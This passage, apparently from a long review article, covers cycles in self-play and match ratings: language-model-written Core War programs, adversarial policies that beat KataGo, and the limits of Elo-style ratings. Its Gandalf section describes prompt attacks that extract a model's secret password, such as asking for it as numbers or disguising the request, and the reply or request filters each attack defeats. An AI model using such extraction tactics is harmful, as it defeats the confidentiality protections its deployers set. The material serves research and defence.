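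They then ran the method for many rounds, starting from 96 different human-written warriors, and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs. They defined a champion's generality as the share of those programs it beat or tied. On average, generality rose over the rounds. One of the better champions beat 254 of the 317 and tied 14 more.

At every history length, including K = 1, champions got better against opponents they had never trained against. The runs with K = 1 also contained many cycles, which counts against the view that cycling prevents progress.

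Champions from the 96 runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each champion's behaviour by its scores against all the human warriors, and these profiles varied less between runs as the rounds went on, while the source code remained as varied as before. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a summary for general readers, compares this to birds and bats evolving wings separately. The convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. Extrapolating the trend, Kumar and colleagues estimated that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

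If separate runs converge, forecasting gets easier, because results from one developer's programs would be evidence about another's. Convergence might also reduce cycling, since Cebra and Strang showed that similar competitors tend to fall into a single order. Their result requires that small changes in a competitor have small effects, but in Core War a small change to the code can completely alter the outcome of a battle.

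The researchers also tried to predict a warrior's generality without running any battles. They used a standard text-embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers, to convert each warrior's source code into a list of numbers. They then fitted a linear model to predict generality from those numbers. On warriors it had not been fitted to, the linear model accounted for 46% of the variation in generality (R² = 0.461). With a smaller embedding model, the R² was almost as high, at 0.442.

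This is impressive for a method that uses no knowledge of how Core War works. But generality is an average over 317 opponents. Two warriors could each beat 60% of them while beating quite different ones, and the prediction would not show which would win a match between them.

### What the fall in cycles means

Kumar and colleagues counted a cycle whenever three champions beat each other in a loop. Across all runs, the number of cycles fell by 77% when K rose from 1 to 10.

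As long as there are no ties, checking trios is enough to tell whether a group of programs has any cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a three-way cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to a three-way cycle.

The 77% result is the clearest published evidence that giving a learner more past opponents reduces cycling when a language model writes the strategies. The game, model and search procedure stayed the same. The result is consistent with AlphaStar's experiments, where past opponents reduced forgetting, and counts against the view that cycling is a fixed property of the game.

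Some cycles remained even with ten past opponents. Kumar and colleagues also give the 77% fall without saying how many cycles there were to begin with. It could be a fall from 10,000 cycles to 2,300 or from 100 to 23, which would mean very different things to a forecaster.

Some of the cycles may be due to luck. If each match between three warriors is effectively a coin toss, they will form a cycle a quarter of the time. Averaging over 20 battles reduces this problem when one warrior is clearly better, but not when they are evenly matched. Without the margins of victory, it's hard to tell how many cycles reflect real differences in style.

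There are other possible explanations for the fall itself:

- **Larger battles.** Warriors trained with K = 10 fought up to ten opponents at once, while those trained with K = 1 fought only one. A crowded battle may reward a different kind of warrior, so the fall might not be due only to memory.
- **Recycled champions.** Every round began with all the earlier champions in the grid, even with K = 1. If the last champion was the equivalent of scissors, the search might already have rock from an earlier round and could simply choose it again. This could have produced extra cycles at K = 1 and made the fall look larger.
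- **Greater strength.** If a longer history also produces stronger warriors, cycles might become rarer because strong strategies cycle less, as Czarnecki and colleagues would predict. The 77% compares all the champions from each setting, not champions of equal strength, so it doesn't rule this out.

Every run also used the same small language model. Kumar and colleagues say that larger models did not do significantly better in preliminary tests, but they give no separate count of cycles for them. A more capable model might find a general strategy sooner, or it might be better at countering the specific opponents it faces, which would produce more cycles.

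### Other language models that write strategies

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had language models write the programs that play each side of two games. Their simplest method keeps one program per side and asks the model to improve each in turn, given the score of the programs' last match. A more elaborate method keeps a varied collection of programs for each side.

One of the games was Car Tag, in which a fast pursuer that turns slowly chases a slower but more agile evader. Dharna and colleagues rated the best programs from each method with Elo, which can't reveal cycles. The differences between methods were small enough to be due to chance, and even a control method that generated new programs without any feedback on results produced strong pursuers.

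The second game, Gandalf, is more revealing. A language model keeps a password secret, and the attacker tries to extract it. The defences come in seven levels. Level 3 blocks any reply that contains the password, while level 5 blocks any request that contains the words "password" or "secret". The successful attacks tended to work against one of these defences and not the other:

| | Level 3 checks the reply | Level 5 checks the request |
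|---|---|---|
| Attacker asks for the secret word as a string of numbers | Attacker usually wins | Defender usually wins |
| Attacker disguises the request, and the reply contains the password | Defender usually wins | Attacker usually wins |

This has the same structure as matching pennies. If the defender uses level 3, the attacker should ask for numbers. The defender should then switch to level 5, the attacker should disguise the request, and the defender should return to level 3. Dharna and colleagues didn't describe this as a cycle, and their programs didn't cycle in training, because the attackers faced fixed defences. But the example shows that strategies for attacking and defending a language model can form a cycle.

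Level 7 of the game combines the earlier checks on requests and replies, and none of the attackers that the models wrote could beat it. A defender who can run every check at once doesn't have to choose between them, so the cycle between levels 3 and 5 no longer matters.

Dharna and colleagues then had the models write new defences against 18 successful attackers. Within ten attempts, the new defences stopped all of them. The experiment ended there, so it doesn't show whether new attackers would have broken these defences or whether the defenders would eventually have returned to an earlier defence.

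Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, tested the method FAMOU on a capture-the-flag game between teams of three simulated boats. In FAMOU, a language model rewrites the teams' strategy code, and each new champion joins the opponents that later programs face. They compared it with two methods that used a fixed set of opponents. Using the same language model as FAMOU, the better of the two, ShinkaEvolve, won 78.0% of its games against opponents from training but 34.2% against new ones, while FAMOU won 74.3% and 61.7%.

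Anyone who saw only the results against familiar opponents would have picked the wrong method. But FAMOU used more computing power than its rivals and differed from them in other ways. When Li and colleagues removed only the step that added champions to the opponents, the overall score fell from 0.521 to 0.450. They ran that test only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

When the best programs from each method played each other, those from OpenEvolve, the third method, beat ShinkaEvolve's despite scoring lower against the standard opponents. This is another case in which overall results gave the wrong forecast for a particular matchup, though it is not a cycle.

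### Mistaking noise for a cycle

These projects choose between candidates using short matches, which can be very misleading. In Li and colleagues' preliminary tests, rankings from three games per opponent had almost no relation to rankings from 20 to 40 games (correlation 0.11). A search that relies on such matches will often replace a good program with a worse one, and its champions may then lose to their predecessors even if the game has no cycle.

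In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), a language model rewrote the rules for one team of agents solely to harm another team. The other team's rules never changed, so a strategic cycle was impossible. Even so, when each candidate had only two test runs, the score reached 0.871 and later fell to 0.508. With more test runs per candidate, it finished at 0.825. A hand-written 20-line program scored a perfect 1.

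The paper attributes the instability to noisy scores combined with the language model's own tendencies, and recommends at least five test runs per candidate. Cartlidge and Bullock's plots had a similar problem, because random drift could look like cycling.

### What would settle the question

In the most informative experiment, researchers would train programs for one game with several methods, repeating each method many times and giving each run the same computing budget. They would keep every version and publish the full table of results, with the number of games behind each entry. Others could then check whether the results contained more cycles than chance would produce.

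The important comparison is between programs of equal strength. If programs trained with and without past opponents are equally strong but form different numbers of cycles, the training method is responsible for the difference. If the difference disappears at equal strength and cycles become rarer as programs improve, that would support the view that skill outweighs cycles. If cycles remain common among the strongest programs under every method, the first view is right, at least for that game.

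Core War would be a good place to start because Kumar and colleagues have published their code. Others could repeat the runs with stronger language models, keep the size of the battles fixed while changing K, and play champions from separate runs against each other.

A game whose cycles are already known would be a useful check on the method. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), for example, uses a language model to write programs that play 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. If a way of counting cycles can't distinguish real ones from noise there, it is unlikely to do so in StarCraft.

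Even a complete table would include only the programs that somebody had trained, so it couldn't show how exploitable the strongest one was.

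## Whether a far weaker player can beat the strongest system

The best-documented attempt to exploit a top program targeted KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) beat it with a program that loses to beginners. If cycles died out near the top of a game, a program as strong as KataGo should lose only to opponents of similar strength.

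### How the attackers trained

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning from the board position. A search then explores possible continuations, using the network to evaluate them. The number of visits, or search steps per move, measures how much KataGo searches to check the network's initial output.

Wang and colleagues gave their attacking program, the adversary, what they call gray-box access. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the network's internal settings. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access to it. KataGo's network did not change throughout.

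The adversary started with a random network and learned much as KataGo had, except that it played all its games against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random player would lose every game to the full program, so training began against an early version of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, it faced later versions and then versions with more search.

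A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass when the computer scoring rules made KataGo the loser. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. But the trick failed once KataGo searched with 32 visits per move, and a hand-written rule against passing early stopped it completely.

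Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against a KataGo that followed this rule, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training took. The table shows how this adversary did against KataGo without the rule.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

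The adversary used only 600 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The last two win rates could easily be off by ten percentage points, because each comes from only 50 games.

Search clearly helps KataGo, but the adversary can partly adapt to it. Against KataGo with little search, an earlier version of the adversary typically set its trap about six moves before the capture. The final version, playing against KataGo with 10 million visits, set it about eight moves before. The researchers also revisited five games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, starting from the last position in which it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

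### A ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as almost any amateur would. Instead it plays elsewhere, and typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring.

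KataGo's main developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe that works on ordinary groups but fails on large loops. Self-play may have failed to correct the error because the opponent made the same error.

KataGo had been public since 2019, a much longer test than OpenAI Five's four days of public play. Many amateurs and professionals had practised with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

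### The cycle

The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played over 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it earned a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu. So KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. (The adversary predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, which may have hurt its play, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.)

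Ratings would have badly mispredicted this match. GNU Go, an old program, ranks at about 10 or 11 kyu, well above the adversary. In results collected by Wang and colleagues, a version of AlphaZero that is probably weaker than KataGo at 4,096 visits rated about 2,100 Elo points above GNU Go. At that gap, the Elo formula gives GNU Go roughly one win in 177,000 games. The adversary should have had even less chance against KataGo.

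The first adversary formed a similar cycle with two versions of KataGo. Late in training, the adversary beat the newest network almost every time but won only about 22% of its games against a much older one, even though the newer network was stronger in ordinary play.

Every cycle found so far includes a weak player, so these results do not show that strong all-round players beat each other in cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues could still be right that strong all-round players can mostly be ranked in a single order. But the results don't fit the strictly layered version of their model, which would have to put KataGo in the same layer as amateurs and the adversary.

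### Other programs and a human attacker

The second adversary had trained only against KataGo, but Wang and colleagues also tried it against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program.

People had more success with the ring strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert Go player, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server, which was based on KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several leading programs, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes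 it as simple enough for an amateur.

These wins show that several programs share the same general weakness, and that exploiting it doesn't require a memorised sequence of moves. They are not further examples of a weak player beating a strong one, because Pelrine is far stronger than the adversary.

### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness and measured how much training an attacker needed as a percentage of the target's. A copy of the target, with 100% as much training, would win half its games, so an attacker that wins half has found a real weakness only if it needed much less training, such as 10%.

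KataGo's developers had already begun the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small fraction of KataGo's self-play games (0.08% at first) from positions where the ring trap was under way. Tseng and colleagues ran the second defence, an arms race in which they trained KataGo to beat the adversary, trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program from scratch with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer can relate distant points on the board directly, while KataGo's convolutional network gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods.

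| Target | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | Attacker's training as share of target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | – | 78% | 467% |

The win rates are for adversaries that the researchers trained specifically against each target. Wang and colleagues produced the May 2023 result. Most of these adversaries were older ones that received extra training, and the shares include the older training. All the adversaries in the table won with variations on the ring.

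Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, called the "gift" attack, against the December 2023 network. The adversary set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is still superhuman, but it did worse when KataGo searched more.

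With at least 16 visits per move, each new version of KataGo in the arms race could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, so the training wasn't cycling. In Simione and Nolfi's terms, this was historical progress (against past opponents) without much global progress (against opponents in general). Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. It won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits, after only 5% as much training as its target.

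The defence also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the version that had been through all nine rounds. This completes a cycle of three programs, in which the original KataGo beats the defended version, the defended version beats the original adversary, and the original adversary beats the original KataGo.

The transformer result is harder to interpret. The program reached roughly the level of top human professionals, but only with a great deal of search. The adversary needed about three quarters as much extra training as the target's own training, a high share because the target was trained only briefly. The result shows that changing the network doesn't remove the weakness, but a fully trained transformer might still take a lot of compute to beat.

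### Later networks

Combining convolutional and transformer layers in one network may help more. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a small convolutional network with one that alternated the two kinds of layer. They played both against the original adversary from 24 openings in which the ring was already on the board. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games and the mixed one lost 24%.

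Both networks had learned from human games, so the 70% figure suggests that networks can misjudge rings without self-play, which Tseng and colleagues had named as a likely cause of the weakness. The improvement to 24% is large, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's developers also got good results against the original adversary before new adversaries beat their networks.

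KataGo's May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, mention ongoing training and experimental support for training transformers. KataGo has since released transformer networks, and the online analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they play better and misread complicated fights less often. That is evidence of better ordinary play, but nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained adversary, so we don't know whether the attack still works on them.

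### A bug or a second kind of strength

On one view, losses like these are bugs that more training will remove. The KataGo community acts on this view. In Lantz's interview in *go lives*, a Go player describes an online group that looks for positions KataGo misreads so that KataGo can train on them. Wang and colleagues also thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make KataGo impractical to exploit.

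The alternative is that average strength and worst-case strength are different quantities. Average strength is how well a program does against the opponents it normally meets, and worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent that suits it least. If so, a developer can raise average strength for years without improving worst-case strength much. Wang and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion, as do Tseng and colleagues.

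If the weaknesses are bugs, a fixed one should stay fixed, and this has largely happened. One adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network, but only 3% after KataGo trained on positions from that adversary. The gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to zero in 200 games.

New attacks should also become harder to find, but the evidence for this is mixed. Against KataGo's official networks, the newest adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% to 75% over a year, while the adversary's training as a share of KataGo's did not rise. The researchers were reusing old adversaries and improving their methods, so KataGo may not have become easier to beat, but there is no sign that it became harder. The results from the arms race were better. The adversary that won 81% of games against the arms race's final version of KataGo at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and training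 the adversary further had stopped helping.

On the two-quantities view, average and worst-case strength can move in opposite directions, as they did in the arms race. They are still related, because more search improves both. A perfect Go player would also have the highest possible level of both, since it would have no weakness to exploit. Tseng and colleagues point out that the rules of Go don't force a developer to trade one for the other.

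Those who consider the weakness a bug can best reply that nobody has fixed the underlying bug yet. Nearly every successful attack used a ring, and the variations look much alike to a human, so a network that learned the general idea might resist them all. KataGo has now trained on many variations without learning it. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project from the research institute FAR.AI, suggests that the newer attacks work by delaying the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect, in which case there may be no single idea to learn.

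The evidence favours treating average and worst-case strength as different quantities, at least for the programs that researchers have attacked. It is still unknown whether enough training would close the gap between them.

### What the favourite's record is worth

Before 2022, a forecaster could have studied thousands of KataGo's games and found no reason to expect it to lose to a beginner. The adversary's record would have been just as misleading, because the adversary loses to amateurs. Knowing how the adversary had trained would have been more useful.

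| What the adversary had trained against | Match | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same network | Original adversary v. 2022 KataGo | 97% |
| A different program | Original adversary v. Leela Zero | 6% |
| A different program | Original adversary v. transformer program | 2.5% |
| An earlier version, before retraining | December 2023 adversary v. May 2024 KataGo | 3% |

The amount of search differs between these matches, but not by enough to explain such a large difference in results. When an opponent has trained against a frozen copy of the favourite, the favourite's rating is almost useless for predicting the result. If the opponent trained on something else, or the favourite has since learned from the opponent's games, the favourite is again very likely to win. Even then, an adversary that wins 3% of its games is winning far more often than expected from its ordinary play.

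So it matters whether the attacker or the defender trains last. In an arms race run by Tseng and colleagues, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders to resist known adversaries. But once a defender releases a fixed program, the next attacker can train against it, and in these experiments the next attacker always found a way to win at some superhuman level of search.

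### What would settle it

The most useful measurement would be how much computing power a new attack takes as KataGo improves. Researchers could take a series of KataGo networks, including the recent transformers, and train several new adversaries against each from different starting points, without reusing old adversaries. For each network, they would record how much computing power an adversary needed to win half its games at a fixed level of search. If that amount rose much faster than the computing power used to train KataGo, the weaknesses would look like bugs that training is gradually removing. If it stayed at around a tenth of the computing power used to train KataGo, average strength would be growing without a matching gain in worst-case strength.

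Researchers would also learn more from failing to find an attack if searches took less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such search, MADRID, which looks for situations that a program handles badly and does not require training an opponent.

A second experiment would test whether self-play causes KataGo's weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program trained with population methods, such as policy-space response oracles, might encounter the ring trap during training and learn to avoid it. The experiment would train a superhuman Go program this way and give new adversaries the same access to it that Wang and colleagues had to KataGo. If training those adversaries took nearly as much computing power as training the program, self-play would account for much of KataGo's weakness.

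## Whether ratings can forecast who wins

A forecast based on ratings would have strongly favoured KataGo over the adversary that beat it. But that adversary was trained solely to beat KataGo, and most forecasts concern programs that were not trained against each other. The three views differ on these ordinary matches too. The higher-rated program should often be the less likely winner if cycles are pervasive, but only rarely if skill outweighs cycles.

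Whether ratings can forecast who wins also depends on whether the forecast is for a single match, a ranking of a group of players, or the share of matches a player will win against the whole group. Ratings can be useless for predicting single matches and still predict each player's share of wins against the group exactly.

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and C beats A 90% of the time, and every pair plays equally often. Each player wins 90% of its matches against one opponent and 10% against the other, so each wins half overall and Elo gives all three the same rating. These ratings correctly predict each player's overall win rate, and a three-way tie is a fair ranking. But they also give each player a 50% chance in every match, when the favourite actually wins 90% of the time.

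Log loss measures how much worse this makes the forecasts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result, averaged over all matches, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores −ln 0.5 = 0.693, while one who knows the true percentages scores −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325. More results don't narrow the gap, because the ratings are still equal after a million matches.

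Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that if every pair has played equally often, fitted Elo ratings reproduce each player's total number of wins, however many cycles there are. Predictions from the ratings can still be wrong about which opponents those wins came against.

### A rating and a remainder

Converting each chance of winning, p, into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), makes it easier to see what ratings leave out. An even match has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has log-odds of +1 and a 27% chance has −1. One unit equals about 174 Elo points. Under Elo's assumptions, A's log-odds of beating C equal A's log-odds of beating B plus B's log-odds of beating C.

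Suppose the log-odds are +1 for A over B, +1 for B over C and −0.5 for A over C, so C is favoured to beat A. A player's rating is the average of its log-odds against everyone, counting 0 against itself. A's rating is (0 + 1 − 0.5)/3 = 0.167, B's is 0 and C's is −0.167. The rating part of each match is the difference between the two players' ratings, and the remainder is the match's log-odds minus that difference.

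| Match | Log-odds | Rating part | Remainder | Forecast from ratings | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +1 | +0.167 | +0.833 | 54% | 73% |
| B over C | +1 | +0.167 | +0.833 | 54% | 73% |
| A over C | −0.5 | +0.333 | −0.833 | 58% | 38% |

The ratings make A the favourite against C, which is wrong. The remainder is a pure cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by 0.833. (The usual way of fitting Elo gives slightly different ratings in the same order.)

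Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues show that any complete table of log-odds splits in exactly one way into a rating part and a cyclic remainder. Elo can be exactly right only if the remainder is zero, which requires the log-odds around every trio to add up to zero. In this example they add up to 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. A common measure of the rating part's importance is its share of the squared log-odds, which is 7% here.

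The remainder can be large even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. A is the favourite against both B and C, and B is the favourite against C, so the order is clear. But if each pair plays once, A wins 1.20 matches on average and B wins 1.28, because B does so well against C. Elo therefore rates B above A, even though A is the favourite when they meet.

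*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with these percentages in which people compare answers from an AI system. If the difference between B and C is easy to notice and A's advantages are subtle, the fitted scores rank B first, even though most people prefer A to B and to C. B's higher rating correctly predicts that it will win more comparisons overall, but wrongly predicts that it would beat A in a direct comparison.

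### Ratings that depend on the schedule

The examples so far assume that every pair plays equally often, which is rare outside a laboratory. Hamilton and colleagues proved that whenever the log-odds leave a remainder, some change in who plays whom will change the final ratings, even after unlimited matches. The effect can be large for the players with log-odds of +1, +1 and −0.5. If one pair never meets, Elo fits the other two results perfectly and forecasts the missing match by adding them.

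| Pairs that play | Order by rating | Forecast for the missing match | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A beats C: 88% | 38% |
| A–B and A–C | C, A, B | C beats B: 82% | 27% |
| B–C and A–C | B, C, A | B beats A: 82% | 27% |

The players are the same under every schedule, but each finishes first under one of them. All three forecasts for the missing match give the wrong player a high chance of winning. Many rating systems also use the ratings to match opponents of similar strength, and Hamilton and colleagues cite a finding that the ratings may then never settle.

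Adding copies of a player has a similar effect. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, and someone enters a second copy of C. B now has two opponents it nearly always beats, and A has two it nearly always loses to. Averaging the log-odds gives B a rating of +1.15, A a rating of −1.15 and both copies of C a rating of 0, although no player's skill has changed. A developer can therefore change the ranking of other players by entering many similar versions of one program.

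### More numbers per player

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed multidimensional Elo, which keeps the rating and adds coordinates to describe a player's style. In the simplest version each player has a rating r and two coordinates, x and y. The forecast log-odds for player 1 against player 2 are

r₁ − r₂ + x₁y₂ − y₁x₂

The last two terms are the payoff in the disc game, so players with equal ratings can still beat each other in a cycle. More pairs of coordinates can be added for players who need a more complicated description.

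They tried the method on eight Go programs: seven versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. Three of the eight formed a cycle. The percentages below are the chances that the first program wins.

| Match | Actual result | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network v. AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with value network v. Zen | 40% | 58% | 46% |
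| AlphaGo with policy network v. Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |

Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matches, and multidimensional Elo predicted all three correctly. But multidimensional Elo had been fitted to these same matches. It uses three numbers per program, or 24 for the eight programs, to fit only 28 pairings, so a close fit was likely. The example shows that Elo can misdescribe a cycle among serious Go programs, but it is weak evidence that the new method can forecast results.

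Bertrand and colleagues ran a better test, in which they hid 20% of the results in a table and predicted them from the rest. They used tables that Czarnecki and colleagues had collected, as well as invented games whose structure they knew. Their own method gives each player a strength u and a consistency v, and forecasts log-odds of

v₁v₂(u₁ − u₂)

A player with high consistency reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. In the example where A wins 60% of its matches against both opponents, A can be the strongest player but have low consistency, which explains why it doesn't win more often. The same two numbers can also describe a cycle if the consistency number is negative for some players, but then they no longer represent strength and consistency.

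On average across the tables, this method predicted the hidden results better than Elo, and better than multidimensional Elo despite using fewer numbers per player. The gains were largest in Blotto and Kuhn poker, which are highly cyclic.

The invented games show how each method can fail. In a game that followed Elo's assumptions exactly, Elo's predictions were almost perfect, while multidimensional Elo was typically off by about 5 percentage points. In a purely cyclic game, Elo was off by about 28 points. When Bertrand and colleagues mixed the two games equally, Elo was off by 19 points and their own method by 18. Their method's error fell to 5 points only when they gave each player a second pair of numbers. A forecaster who doesn't know how complicated a game is can therefore easily give each player too few numbers.

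In tables of random results, rating methods that used more numbers per player made worse predictions because they fitted the noise. The extra numbers also didn't help in Connect Four or small-board Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues couldn't explain why.

They also applied their method to results from strong human players. Using only pairs who had met more than 80 times, they found that chess was fully transitive. StarCraft II was less clearly transitive, even among pairs who had played more than 200 games. This fits the view that skill outweighs cycles in chess, and StarCraft's reputation for counter-strategies. But people who play each other that often are an unusual sample, and are probably similar in strength.

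### Nash averaging and alpha-Rank

Other repairs change how much each opponent counts. Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, starts with an imaginary game in which two people each choose a program from the table, and the payoff is the log-odds of one program beating the other. An equilibrium of this game is a mix of programs that no program beats on average. As in Nash clustering, the method uses the most even equilibrium, and it scores each program by its average log-odds against that mix.

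This solves the problem of copies. With one copy of C, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a weight of a third each. With two copies, A and B still get a third each and the copies of C get a sixth each, so every score stays at 0. Adding weak programs doesn't distort the scores either, because the equilibrium gives them no weight.

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) applied Nash averaging to ten trained teams in simulated soccer, and only three received any weight. The paper describes these three as non-transitive. The first won or drew 59.7% of its games against the second, which won or drew 71.1% against the third. Draws count for both teams in these figures, so the first team may not have won more games than it lost against the second.

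Nash averaging doesn't help predict single matches. It gives rock, paper and scissors a score of 0 each, so they tie, as they do under Elo. Its scores can also jump after a tiny change in the results. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues give an example with three programs, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and A and C are almost even. If C wins 50.5% of its games against A, all three score 0. If A wins 50.5% instead, A takes all the weight in the equilibrium and B's score falls to about −1.5, because only B's results against A now count towards it. Telling these two cases apart with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 games between A and C.

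The method can also evaluate programs on a set of tasks by treating each task as an opponent. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that the method may then judge the programs on just a few of the tasks, and that users can't give important tasks more weight. The method is also harder to extend to contests with several players or shared interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first rating for such contests that copies don't distort.

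*α-Rank* (2019) replaces the equilibrium with a model of evolution. Imagine a population of m individuals who all use the same strategy, until one switches to another. If the newcomer's payoff is higher by Δ, it takes over the population with probability

(1 − e^(−αΔ))/(1 − e^(−αmΔ))

The setting α controls how strongly selection favours better strategies. As newcomers keep appearing, the population moves from strategy to strategy, and each strategy's score is the share of time the population spends on it. This scoring still works when strategies form a cycle, because the population can keep moving around the cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, it spends a third of its time on each strategy.

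The scores depend on α. Take the players with log-odds of +1, +1 and −0.5 again, use the log-odds as Δ, and let m be 50. If α is 1, the population spends about 45% of its time on A and 28% each on B and C. A does better because C, the only strategy that beats it, has a small advantage and takes longer to replace it. If α is 10, the population spends about a third of its time on each strategy, because even a small advantage almost guarantees a takeover. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software package for research on games, recommends a high α so that the scores match the theory behind them, but a high α discards the margins of victory, which a forecaster needs.

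The method also takes a lot of computation in games with several distinct roles, because it has to consider every combination of strategies. According to *α^α-Rank* (2019), the transition table has a row and a column for each combination. Three roles with 100 strategies each would need a million rows and a million columns.

### Playing strength as a function of compute

The best evidence for ratings comes from experiments that trained many programs for the same game with different amounts of computing power. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did it for Connect Four and Pentago, using AlphaZero-style programs. In all three games, ratings rose smoothly with the logarithm of training compute.

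Neumann and Gros relate Elo ratings to the probability of winning a match. A player with strength γ has a rating of 400 log₁₀ γ, and a player with strength γ₁ beats one with strength γ₂ with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of Elo points, γ is proportional to a power of compute. If that power were one half, for example, ten times as much compute would add 200 points and give the program with more compute a 76% chance of winning. A forecaster could then use compute to predict a match between two programs before anyone had trained them.

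*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) later tested the scaling laws on checkers and Oware, a traditional African board game, and found that they held fully in some cases and only partially in others.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that getting stronger eventually makes no practical difference against a fixed opponent. Chess programs may keep improving over many more orders of magnitude of compute, but they can already beat any human. An 800-point lead gives a 99% chance of winning and a 1,200-point lead gives 99.9%, so the extra 400 points barely change the forecast.

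These curves are strong evidence against the idea that self-play mostly goes in circles, because more compute would not steadily raise ratings in a purely cyclic game. But the same researchers trained all of these programs in the same way, so the programs are likely to share strengths and weaknesses. The curves also show averages, which can rise smoothly even if the program with less compute wins in some pairings. Compute would have been a poor guide to KataGo's match with its adversary, which won after far less training. Compute is probably a good basis for forecasting a match between two programs trained with the same method, but it is a much weaker one when the methods differ or one program has trained against the other.

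### Cycles in judgements of language models

Language models now receive ratings much as chess players do. On the website Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A version of the Elo formula turns the votes into a ranking.

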